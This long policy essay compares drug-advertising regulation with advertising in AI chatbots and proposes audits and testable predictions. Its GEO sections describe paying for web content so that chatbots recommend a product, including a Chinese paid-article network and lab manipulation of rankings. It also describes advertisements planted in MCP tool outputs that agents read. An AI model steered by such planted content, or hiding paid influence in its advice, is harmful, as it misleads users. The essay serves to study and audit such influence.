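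Under OpenAI's rules, advertisements should also not appear in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship or grief. OpenAI states more broadly on a help page that advertisements do not appear near personal health topics. Deciding what counts takes judgement, since somebody who asks which hay fever tablets are best is also discussing their health. Southern notes that by August OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times without removing the original promise about regulated topics, so a user who reads only that page will expect stricter rules than the ones in force.

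OpenAI's regime is stronger than FDA's in one respect, because OpenAI reviews each advertisement and the page it links to before the advertisement runs, while FDA mostly acts afterwards. Automated systems do most of OpenAI's reviewing, and some advertisements go to human reviewers. But FDA generally publishes its letters to companies, and OpenAI's policy does not commit it to publishing its decisions. OpenAI can also change its rules at any time, and it has a growing financial reason to loosen them. Its advertising business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of August (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October the business covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

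### Google's drug advertisements

Unlike OpenAI, Google allows some drug advertisements in its AI search products. Maier and colleagues report that it started showing advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. In October 2026 it began testing advertisements for some pharmaceutical products, including prescription drugs, in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Schwartz, who edits a news site about search engines, reports that the test covers only the United States and uses Google's standard text and shopping formats, in sections labelled "Sponsored".

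Google told Schwartz that it had not changed its policy on drug advertising and had only let advertisements it already accepted in ordinary search appear in its AI products. Schwartz looked for drug advertisements in those products and found none, so the test was probably small at first. Canada's health ministry similarly allowed reminder advertisements by reinterpreting an existing rule.

### What separates the advertisement from the answer

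Labeling a box as an advertisement doesn't show that the answer above it is independent. OpenAI separates ChatGPT's answers from its advertisements by running them on different systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its meaning, then looks for matching advertisements. A separate language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the system then holds an auction and shows the winner as a sponsored placement.

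Information therefore flows from the conversation to the advertisement. The answer stays independent only if nothing flows back, but information can flow back in at least one way. Users can press a button to ask ChatGPT about an advertisement, and OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has left the relevant memory setting on. This creates conditions close to those of the *Lancet Digital Health* experiment, in which models that had read a drug advertisement recommended the drug more often. The promotion is not hidden, however, because the user has chosen to bring the advertisement in.

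Two outside studies have checked how ChatGPT's advertisements look in practice. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes one, an audit published in August by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 advertisements. The advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers.

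They also found that accounts representing poorer people received more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% with each additional $1,000 of household income, which compounds to about 64% over a difference of $50,000. The researchers could not tell whether this came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or differences in the simulated conversations. They found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. Real differences in exposure may be larger, because people who pay for a more expensive plan see no advertisements.

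The second study comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking such advertisements. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that the company tried 50,006 shopping-related prompts in the United States on July 23. ChatGPT showed an advertisement for 26% of them, always in a single box below the answer. When an advertisement appeared, the advertiser's website was among the answer's sources only 3.6% of the time, and the answer mentioned the brand 4.4% of the time.

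These figures are reassuring, but they don't prove that the answers were independent of the advertisements. An advertisement could make an answer less favorable to a rival without adding the advertiser's name. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare answers to the same question with and without the advertisement. Paid accounts might provide that comparison, but the researcher would first have to rule out any difference between the models behind the plans.

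SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. Southern cautions that these were commercial queries, so the results don't show that advertisements reach the private health conversations OpenAI's rules protect. The Google data date from June 30, more than three months before the drug test began, and repeating the measurement now would show how much Google's figure has changed.

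Advertisements can also reach an AI system through channels that neither company's advertising policy was written for. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often use outside software tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Ads for Agents* (2026) searched public MCP servers and found 76 software packages containing advertisements. If a tool returns an advertisement along with the information the agent requested, the model may read both before advising the user, who may never see the advertisement. Consumer law on hidden promotion could still apply, but enforcing it would require tracing a recommendation back to one of many small software makers.

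### Who is lobbying

No public figures show how much companies spend to influence rules on AI persuasion or drug advertising. Technology companies' lobbying totals indicate only what resources they have. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, spent about $24 million. Both spent far less than the drug industry, which spent $380 million that year.

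Election spending is larger. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours one national framework for AI over separate state laws. Its aims are much wider than advertising, but if Congress overrode state AI laws, laws like Utah's might disappear.

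The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that digital companies spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions on all subjects. Companies disagreed over the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, citing legal uncertainty, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, according to PPC Land.

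The Commission is now simplifying its digital laws while proposing the Digital Fairness Act. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, told a conference of privacy professionals in November that simplification did not mean deregulation or weaker protections (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Companies that sell advertising in chatbots can now lobby the Parliament and 27 national governments. Those governments don't pay for what people buy on a chatbot's advice, so they lack the financial reason they had to resist drug advertising.

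## Which lessons carry over to AI?

Some findings about drug promotion do not depend on doctors, so they may also apply to chatbots that recommend shoes or loans. Five of them lead to testable predictions. The percentages given for these predictions are rough judgements, because too few countries have regulated AI promotion for anyone to calculate the odds.

### Permission is hard to withdraw once companies depend on it

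Every attempt to ban direct-to-consumer drug advertising in the United States and New Zealand has failed, and so did both attempts to relax Europe's ban. Part of the reason is inertia. Another part is probably money, because drug companies and the media that carry their ads lose income if the rules tighten.

Advertising money is reaching chatbots quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ChatGPT's advertising was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The pre-holiday rate of $2 billion, double the August figure, is a safer guide. American spending on direct-to-consumer drug advertising took nine years to grow from about $1 billion to $4.2 billion.

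OpenAI also says that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. If a government banned advertisements in chatbots, OpenAI could tell its users that it had to charge them or limit their free use. Broadcasters had a less popular argument for keeping drug commercials, since viewers would hardly notice if a television network lost them.

Dependence on advertising doesn't make a ban impossible when the evidence of harm is overwhelming. Cigarettes are the best example. Congress banned cigarette commercials from American television and radio starting in January 1971, although cigarette makers were among television's largest advertisers. But that ban took effect five years before the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to commercial speech, and nobody has comparable evidence of harm from chatbot advertisements.

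The United States is a poor place to test this lesson, because courts there might block a ban however much companies earned. Elsewhere, the lesson predicts that at most three of the 89 countries in ChatGPT's advertising market in October 2026 will ban labelled advertisements in general chatbots for adults by the end of 2030 (85%). Governments seldom ban anything that quickly, so the prediction could come true even if the lesson does not carry over to AI. It would be stronger evidence for the lesson if most of the bans came from countries where chatbot advertising started late or earned little (60%).

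### Rules written for one format often don't fit the next

The FDA's rules on listing risks suited magazine pages but worked badly for television and search advertisements. Officials write rules for the formats that already exist, so companies that move to a new one can have years before officials adapt the rules.

The same gap is opening with AI. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) argues that current rules assume separate, recognisable advertisements. Seven of the nine companies Kopp surveyed were, or probably were, placing advertisements in AI chats or using the chats to target advertisements elsewhere. FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI covers drug development but not advertising and promotion, as former FDA official Jason Cober notes in an article from RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

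Broad rules are preferable to narrow ones because they can cover every format, as the EU's ban on hiding commercial intent and the US ban on deceptive practices arguably do already. But broad rules still leave companies unsure how to comply. The adequate provision requirement was also general, and it helped companies little until FDA told them how to satisfy it. Nobody has yet explained where a label should go when a sponsor has paid a chatbot's operator to leave out a cheaper rival.

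If a government adopts a rule in 2027 that defines chatbot advertising as sponsored boxes or sponsored passages, it will probably have to amend the rule or issue new guidance to cover another format by the end of 2030 (80%). The lesson would be wrong if the rule lasted that long unchanged and independent audits found little paid promotion outside the formats it covers. A rule against hidden payment in any form is less likely to need an amendment or new guidance for another format by then (55%).

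### Closing one channel can move promotion somewhere less visible

The drug evidence on displacement is mixed. Chiou and Tucker found that some searchers moved to sites the FDA did not regulate, but Dubois and Pakes predicted that a ban on direct-to-consumer advertising would also reduce sales visits.

Besides buying advertisements in chatbots, sellers can already pay for web pages that influence what a chatbot recommends, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as shaping content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or name it. If a government banned labelled advertisements in chatbots, a vitamin maker that used to buy an advertisement below ChatGPT's answers could instead pay an agency to publish articles that rank its tablets first. The chatbot might then recommend the tablets as its own advice, with no label.

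This can work because a chatbot with web search collects pages that match the question, keeps a shortlist of the best matches and writes its answer from them. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the seller's task in two. Some text has to resemble the questions buyers ask, so that the page gets onto the shortlist, and some has to persuade the model to rank the product highly. Because the shortlist has a fixed length, a slightly better match can turn a page the model would never have read into one of its main sources.

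#### A paid network in China

The best evidence on this trade comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented a company and paid a GEO agency to publish two articles promoting it. They started from the accounts that posted those articles, searched three Chinese content platforms for the names of other clients, and kept accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as copying each other's titles. They collected articles from 1,985 accounts and classed 466,357 of the articles, dating back to 2019, as paid promotion. Software did most of the classifying, so the total is approximate.

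The median account on the main platform had nine followers, so the sellers were evidently writing for search engines and AI systems. Most of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, but among those for smaller brands, 17% promoted health products and 14% financial services, where bad advice can do more harm.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants, in Chinese, which brands to choose in categories the network was promoting. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, had the highest share, at 18%. The overall share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and every page that named the client, some of which were genuine coverage. ChatGPT cited none of the network's own pages, but the researchers tested older OpenAI models through a programming interface, so the result may not hold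 for the current app.

It is much less clear that the articles changed what the assistants recommended. In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%, but nobody knows how often they would have named the clients without the articles. Clients that published more did not appear more often. In five product categories the assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers, and in four they did so in 17% or fewer.

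Laboratory experiments have found much larger effects. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that adding text to the pages that four older models read put the target product in the top five 91.4% of the time. The added text always reached the model in that experiment, but on the open web it often won't. According to Rijo, ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, although an uncited page could still influence an answer.

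#### How large the trade is in 2026

There is no reliable total for GEO spending. Superlines, which sells GEO software, notes that published market estimates mix software, agency services and other spending. Surveys suggest that many companies pay for GEO but most spend little. The marketing agency Scribewise polled 205 executives and marketing managers in the United States, and 55% had budgeted for GEO, Digiday reports. In a survey by Clutch, a directory of marketing agencies, 78% of companies funded GEO, but 57% of the budgets were below $2,000 a month. Both firms benefit if GEO looks popular, so the true shares may be lower.

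Stacker, which distributes sponsored articles to thousands of publishers, told Axios that its annual recurring revenue rose from about $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million in March 2026 (*GEO drives new brand-media deals*, 2026). It credited much of the growth to demand from brands that want AI systems to cite them.

GEO is probably still much smaller than AI advertising. If 100,000 American companies each spent $24,000 a year on it, the total would be $2.4 billion. Crealytics reports that the research firm EMARKETER forecast in May that US spending on AI advertising would reach $32 billion in 2026, though that figure includes advertisements beside AI-written search summaries. A small budget can still buy a lot of GEO, because articles are cheap to produce. Tang and colleagues cite a Chinese newspaper headline that put the price of "poisoning" an AI model at 9.9 yuan, less than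 $2.

#### Would a ban make it grow?

GEO was growing before ChatGPT had advertisements, and it is still growing where they are legal. Agencies also sell GEO and advertisements together. *ChatGPT Ads And GEO* (Campbell, 2026) describes a webinar in which OpenAI and the marketing agency Go Fish Digital explained how paid advertisements differ from unpaid mentions and how companies can measure both. If each makes the other more effective, a ban on advertisements could reduce spending on GEO, just as a ban on drug advertisements reduced sales visits in Dubois and Pakes's simulation.

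Axios gives a reason to expect the opposite. It reported in April that brands were relying on coverage from independent websites because the market for chatbot advertisements was still so new. If that is right, GEO should have grown more slowly in countries where ChatGPT began selling advertisements earlier. OpenAI started in the United States in February and opened its self-service tool to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa at the end of August. A researcher with data on GEO budgets in several countries could test this now.

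Drug companies offer another test because OpenAI does not accept advertisements for prescription drugs. *AI is quietly rewriting your brand narrative* (O'Donnell, 2026), published in a European trade magazine, reports that clients who dislike ChatGPT's answers about their brands ask whether they can influence them. A sponsored article, *Pharma marketers need a share-of-answer strategy before AI spend* (BioPharma Dive, 2026), urges drug marketers to plan for the AI tools that health professionals use. Both articles promote marketing services, so they show that agencies see demand, but not that drug companies have moved their budgets.

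A ban would most likely shift only some of the advertising into other forms. In the year after a country bans labelled chatbot advertisements, unlabelled paid articles will probably make up a growing share of the pages that chatbots cite there, compared with a similar country without a ban (65%). But spending on GEO will probably replace less than half of the lost advertising (80%), because the exceptions to Canada's DTCA ban replaced only a small part of the advertising it prevented. If the share of paid articles stayed flat or fell, the lesson would not carry over.

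### Disclosure alone protects weakly

In the experiments on drug commercials and e-books, people received the information in a warning or label but did not discount the message enough.

AI gives an advertisement's label a second audience, because a model may read the advertisement before it answers. The drug advertisements that Shryock described influenced the models' choices despite being labeled.

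GEO is harder to label. Wen and colleagues propose that chatbots mark an answer when its sources carry clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or code that identifies a page as sponsored. Because too many labels would make people distrust accurate answers, they would use only signals that rarely produce false alarms. But a seller who wants to hide a payment will leave those signals out. The labels would then fall mainly on honest sponsors, and Wen and colleagues warn that this could reward concealment.

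The Center for Humane Technology (2025), an advocacy group, calls existing advertising rules essentially obsolete because a chatbot could promote a product by steering a conversation towards a topic. Its example is a job seeker whose chatbot talks about clothes because fashion retailers pay more than career counsellors. An auditor with access to the system could look for such influence by comparing its answers with and without the commercial incentive, so the center overstates the case when it calls the influence virtually impossible to detect.

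The best objection to this lesson is that better disclosure works. Giving people numbers made them more cautious about an Alzheimer's drug, and a notice telling British participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them made them harder to persuade. The lesson therefore applies more to short labels than to disclosure in general. On that basis, a "Sponsored" label should remove less than half of a persuasive chatbot's effect in large experiments where people spend their own money (80%). A notice that names the sponsor and says the chatbot is trying to sell should do better than the label (65%), but nobody has shown that people will keep reading such a notice after months of use.

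### Rules lose force without steady monitoring

The FDA sent far fewer letters about drug ads over time, even as companies submitted far more promotional material. A company has less reason to be careful if it expects nobody to review its ads, and it loses little if a letter arrives after the campaign has ended.

The Chinese GEO network suggests that sellers may respond to a burst of attention by changing the format of their promotions. In March 2026 the national broadcaster exposed a service that had made leading AI assistants recommend a fictitious product. The broadcaster used ranked lists as its example. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the network's articles on its main platform in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Articles built around a buyer's question, such as which brand to choose, rose from 14% to 22%, and other formats also grew. The number of accounts publishing promotions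 each month did not fall.

One bicycle brand's campaign changed even faster. Ranked lists made up 87 of its 118 articles between March and August. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 new articles took other forms, many claiming to correct misleading rankings. A bulletin from China's internet regulator criticised GEO that month. Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused the switch, and clients may have wanted something new. Still, a regulator looking only for ranked lists would have missed most of the new articles.

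AI could make monitoring much cheaper, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI regulators will repeat the FDA's experience. Wen and colleagues estimate that auditors could test chatbots through their public APIs for roughly $50 to $300. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), an AI judge distinguished manipulated text from clean text for every method that meaningfully raised a product's rank.

Inexpensive tools help only if someone keeps using them. The judge in *GEO-Bench* examined text written to manipulate a ranking, but each article in the Chinese network reads like ordinary writing. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms should look for coordinated accounts rather than judge single articles. Linked accounts on different platforms typically copied each other's titles within about half an hour, which is hard to explain as coincidence. Auditors also have to ask each question in many wordings.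 When Wen and colleagues rephrased 30 questions, the Gemini models cited a different set of websites every time.

Repeating the experiment behind the Chinese figures in October 2027, with an updated list of accounts, would test this lesson. If regulators do not audit AI assistants regularly, at least 4% of cited pages should again trace to coordinated paid accounts (65% likely). If a regulator publishes audits every few months and penalises repeat offenders, the share should fall. A lasting fall without audits would be evidence against the lesson, unless the assistants had changed how they choose sources.

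### What to expect from permissive and restrictive AI rules

Permissive AI rules would allow labelled promotion under conditions, as the United States and the EU now do, while restrictive rules would ban promotion even in labelled boxes.

| | Permissive AI regime | Restrictive AI regime |
|---|---|---|
| Political support | Sellers and AI companies defend the permission, so tightening conditions is easier than banning promotion | Companies lobby for exceptions, but an early ban is easier to keep than a late one is to pass |
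| New formats | Regulators have to keep deciding where labels go | Regulators have to keep deciding what counts as advertising rather than information |
| Displacement | Labelled advertisements and GEO grow side by side | Less promotion overall, but more of it unlabelled |
| Disclosure | Labels reduce the effect of promotion a little | Labels do little, because illegal sellers don't use them |
| Monitoring | Auditors check that payment does not change the answers | Auditors look for payments that nobody admits making |

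A permissive regime would probably expose people to more promotion, and each year of growth would make the decision harder to reverse. A restrictive regime would have drawbacks too. OpenAI could respond to lost revenue by cutting free access, which would most hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Disease-awareness campaigns, which OpenAI now accepts in the United States, would disappear from chatbots unless the law exempted them. New and small companies would lose a lawful way to become known, while the leading brands that chatbots already name most often would keep their advantage.

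A ban could also make promotion harder to study. Outside researchers could audit ChatGPT's advertisements because they were visibly advertisements. To trace unlabelled promotion, Tang and colleagues first had to buy articles for an invented company, and they estimate that they found only about two thirds of the accounts their method could reach on the main platform.

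## Which lessons do not carry over?

The drug research on prescribing and patient benefit comes from a market where patients need a doctor's prescription to buy the advertised drug, an official label limits what a company may claim, and every viewer sees the same commercial. Most AI promotion has none of these features. Without them, people lose some protections but also avoid some dangers, so AI promotion isn't necessarily worse for people than drug advertising.

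### Selling without a doctor

Doctors granted many doubtful requests in the actor trial, but they also refused many. When a chatbot recommends running shoes, no third party has to approve the purchase, so more recommendations should lead to a sale, and nobody will catch a bad one beforehand.

Shoppers have some protections that patients lack, though. Patients often can't tell whether a drug helped them, because they might have recovered anyway. Economists call such products credence goods. Someone who buys running shoes knows within a week whether they fit, can usually return them, and has a reason to be careful because they pay the whole price. These protections are weaker for loans, investments and food supplements. A borrower, for example, may not learn the full cost of a loan until months later. The lack of a gatekeeper therefore matters most for a minority of products, which rules could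 treat separately.

Patients also hear from doctors and television commercials separately, so they can distrust one and rely on the other. A chatbot can be both adviser and advertising medium. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, researchers put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI products. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that named a product or brand, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini chatbot and 2% for its AI Overviews. The researchers did not find that anyone had paid for these preferences, but a sponsor who could influence them would benefit from advice that sounds personal.

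OpenAI is already testing a format that combines the roles of adviser and seller. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, people who click on an advertisement in ChatGPT can chat with a "Sponsored Agent", an AI agent that a business sponsors. Users can see from the click that they have moved from adviser to seller, but they may forget this after several messages.

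Doctors have a professional duty to act in their patients' interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots have no such fiduciary duty to their users and could put an advertiser first without telling them. It proposes chatbots that would have to disclose conflicts of interest and, in serious cases, decline to answer. A chatbot that met this standard could do part of a gatekeeper's job, such as comparing an advertised loan with cheaper ones in seconds, which few people could get a professional to do. This is a good argument for allowing labelled advertisements beside a chatbot's answers, but only if payment doesn't affect the answers.

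AI advice can influence care even when a doctor acts as gatekeeper. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China in *Directional AI Advice*. They randomly offered half the patients of certain doctors a chatbot to consult before the appointment. The chatbot had no sponsor, but its advice leaned toward diagnostic tests and away from antibiotics. It attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability.

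Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from 23%. These effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. A chatbot with a commercial bias could probably influence prescriptions in the same way, and it might have the most influence on the doctors who listen most to their patients.

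### Claims with nothing to check them against

The FDA can compare a drug commercial with the drug's approved label and see whether it omits a serious risk. Most products have no approved label. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for their factual claims, but usually no agency has reviewed that evidence in advance. Some claims, such as that a novel is gripping, can't be checked. Even perfect fact-checking would have missed most of the steering in the book experiment.

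An approved label would not solve this problem, because it limits what a company may claim about a drug but does not show which of several suitable drugs a patient should take. A check against the labels would therefore have found little wrong with the models' advice in the *Lancet Digital Health* study. Advice about some other products is easier to check. A regulator can see at once that a chatbot recommended a flight costing twice as much as another with a similar schedule, or a loan with a far higher interest rate than the user could have got elsewhere.

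The drug evidence is least useful for political persuasion. People who disagree about taxes or immigration have no agreed document to check a chatbot's arguments against, and US courts protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The FTC policy that Xu and colleagues quote treats promotion as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is impartial, but the policy covers advertising, not political argument. A rule modelled on fair balance might therefore survive in court for a chatbot that sells vitamins but not for one that campaigns for a candidate.

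### No two conversations are alike

Drug companies must send FDA a copy of each advertisement, and anyone can record a commercial and study it later. With a chatbot, there may be no single advertisement to submit. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an account of the February 2026 launch, reports that OpenAI tailors advertisements to the conversation, the user's chat history and location, and other personal information, although users can turn personalisation off.

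The answers also vary when the same question is repeated. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that when ChatGPT was asked the same question twice, on average only about 18% of all the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the study counted different names for the same phone as different products.

Promotion inside a chatbot's answers therefore happens in private, like a sales representative's visit to a doctor. But a chatbot's operator can store every word, which would give a regulator better evidence about AI promotion than FDA has ever had about those visits. However, the records contain people's private conversations, and outsiders seldom see them. According to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), most real-world audits of personalization algorithms have no inside access. Without it,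 auditors struggle to build a representative sample and can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Testing a model with and without the sponsor

The difference that most helps regulators is that they can repeat a test on a model. The researchers who sent actors to doctors needed a year to complete the visits, and they could not repeat a visit with a doctor who had forgotten the first one. A model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues used this repetition to isolate the effect of a drug advertisement. Shryock reports that they advise AI developers and health systems to test with and without promotional content too.

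A regulator could turn this into a routine audit of a shopping assistant:

1. The auditor lists every point where a sponsor's money could affect an answer, such as hidden instructions, advertisements in the text the model reads, and paid placement in the search results it uses.
2. The auditor collects questions that real people have asked, writes several versions of each, and decides in advance what to count. For hay fever tablets, this could be which brand the answer names first, whether it mentions a cheaper equivalent, and how many caveats it attaches to each brand.
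3. The operator runs every question through the live system with the sponsor's material and again without it, keeping the model version, settings and user history the same.
4. The operator then replaces the sponsor's material with unrelated text of the same length, to check whether any added text would have changed the answers. It also substitutes a rival's material. If promotion is driving the recommendations, they should now favour the rival.
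5. The operator repeats every run many times, because the answers vary by chance.
6. Scorers who don't know which version they are reading record the results.
7. The auditor publishes the difference with its margin of error, and repeats the audit whenever the operator changes the model or the advertising system.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that recommend the sponsor's product without and with its material, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each version:

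n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 240 answers per version for a rise from 35% to 47.6%, as in the drug study, and about 4,000 for a rise from 35% to 38%. These are minimums because the calculation treats the answers as independent, and repeated answers to one question tend to be similar. Adding questions therefore helps more than adding repetitions.

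The test has to run on the product that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared ChatGPT's website with the programming interface that software developers use, sending each question to the interface a fraction of a second after the website. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. An outsider can't remove the advertising from the live product, so the audit needs the operator's cooperation or a legal order. The EU may have a legal route, because on August 31, 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, but it is unclear whether the audits will include a test like this.

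The audit has weaknesses even with full access. If a developer trained the model to favour a sponsor, there is no text to remove, so the auditor would need a version trained without the sponsor's influence. The audit would also miss the existing preference for famous brands that Wanjek described, so the auditor should compare the answers with an outside standard too, such as prices or medical guidelines. An operator could behave better during the audit, so the auditor should check some answers from ordinary accounts that the operator can't recognise as the auditor's.

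### Who is responsible for a sponsored recommendation

A drug company usually makes the drug, pays for the commercial and is responsible to the FDA for its content. An AI recommendation can involve three companies: a developer that trained the model, a deployer that built a service with it and wrote the hidden instructions, and a sponsor that paid for the recommendation.

Deployers have a lot of control, since instructions alone made every model in the book experiment persuasive. Developers matter too, because the drug advertisements influenced some companies' models far more than others, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*.

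*FunnelAudit* (2026) describes a way to divide responsibility in systems that recommend products or content. The auditor treats the system as a set of switches, each with a named owner, a normal setting and one alternative setting, and tests every combination. Suppose a travel assistant recommends a sponsored flight in 60% of its replies. Removing only the travel site's hidden instruction, or only the airline's advertisement in the text the model reads, reduces this to 55%. Removing both reduces it to 20%. Each company could truthfully say that its own part made little difference, and only the combined test would show that together they caused most of the sponsored recommendations.

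Each added switch doubles the number of tests, so three switches require eight tests and ten require 1,024. The method also can't switch off a preference that came from training. Split responsibility makes enforcement harder than it is for a drug commercial, but it gives regulators more than one company that could fix the problem.

When AI agents read web pages for people, website publishers also have a stake in what users see. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that publishers want agents to show users the advertisements on their pages, but AI companies have little reason to show advertisements that earn them nothing. This happens to protect users from some advertising, but not from advertising that pays the AI company.

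### Why the effect sizes can't be compared

In Sinkinson and Starc's 2015 estimates, 10% more statin commercials raised a company's revenue by 0.76%. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points over an ordinary search page. The ratio of these numbers, about 50, doesn't measure how much more persuasive chatbots are than commercials, because the first is a percentage change in revenue and the second is a percentage-point change in people's choices.

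| | Statin commercials (0.76%) | Book chatbot (38.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in promotion | 10% more commercials, on top of heavy advertising | A persuasive chatbot instead of a search page |
| People counted | Insured people, including those who saw no commercials | Only people who had agreed to choose a book |
| Outcome | Revenue from prescriptions | Choice of a book at no cost |
| Rivals | Kept their advertising steady | Did not promote their books |
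| Period | Months | One session |

The size of an effect depends on who is counted. In Chen and colleagues' hospital experiment, prescribing fell by 4.6 points among all the patients offered the chatbot. Only 17% used it, so if the offer affected nobody else, the fall among users was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. The statin figure is like the 4.6 because it averages over many people whom the commercials never reached, while the book figure is like the 27.

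A hypothetical e-book market shows how the book result might look as an elasticity. Suppose sponsored books make up 22.4% of sales among people who use a search page and 61.2% among people who use a persuasive chatbot, as in the experiment. A buyer who switches from search to the chatbot is then 173% more likely to choose a sponsored book. If 5% of buyers use the chatbot, sponsored sales are 8.7% higher than if nobody did. A 10% increase in chatbot use, to 5.5% of buyers, raises sponsored sales by another 0.8%, almost the same as the statin figure. But if 20% of buyers already used the chatbot, a 10% increase in use would raise sponsored sales by 2.6%. We can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because the experiment doesn't show how many buyers consult a chatbot that promotes products.

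The calculation also assumes that people would choose the same way with their own money. Only about 35% of participants kept their book when offered $1 instead. If people who chose sponsored books kept them at that rate, the 38.8-point shift in choices would shrink to about 14 points for books that people valued at more than $1. When a pilot offered $2, almost everyone took the money. So few participants would have bought a book at full price, and those few may be harder to persuade.

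Competition would reduce both figures. The 0.76% falls to 0.21% if a rival also runs 10% more commercials. In the experiment, nobody was promoting the other books. If every publisher paid for the same persuasion, much of the effect would probably cancel out.

The actor trial is a closer match for the book experiment because both measured the outcome of a single encounter. In the actor trial, a brand request had an effect of 22 points for one illness and 45 for the other. The book result falls between the two, so the chatbot's large effect is less unusual than a comparison with the statin elasticity suggests. The match is still imperfect because the actors asked for a drug, while the chatbots tried to sell a book.

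A field experiment on a live chatbot would make the figures comparable. Search engines already run similar experiments. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes one in which a platform assigned about 10% of its users to see different numbers of advertisements. Half of these users saw one advertisement per search, and each user's assignment stayed the same throughout.

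A chatbot's operator could vary the amount of promotion in the same way for several months. It would need to record what each group spent on the sponsor's products, on rival products and in total, along with returns and the cost of the promotion. Researchers could then calculate an elasticity and separate business stealing from market expansion. An audit of answers can't replace this experiment because it doesn't measure what consumers do. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) makes the same point about audits that count how often chatbots name a brand.

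### People who needed the product

The best argument for direct-to-consumer drug advertising is that it brings untreated patients to a doctor. AI promotion would have a comparable benefit only if it reached people who lacked something that would help them a great deal and who would not otherwise have heard of it.

OpenAI makes a similar claim, that advertisements can help people discover options "they might not have found otherwise". That is plausible for a new company or a small local business, which a chatbot may not know about. However, Deda found that about one in seven ChatGPT advertisements were unrelated to the subject of the question. The book experiment also gave no sign that persuasion led people to something they valued more.

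A chatbot user has also usually asked a question already, and the chatbot can suggest a doctor or a useful product without anyone paying for the suggestion. In the Chinese hospital, an unsponsored chatbot changed the care patients received, leading to more diagnostic tests. Among the same patients, testing was still 1.6 points higher in the months after the experiment, although the reduction in prescribing faded. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the additional tests benefited patients.

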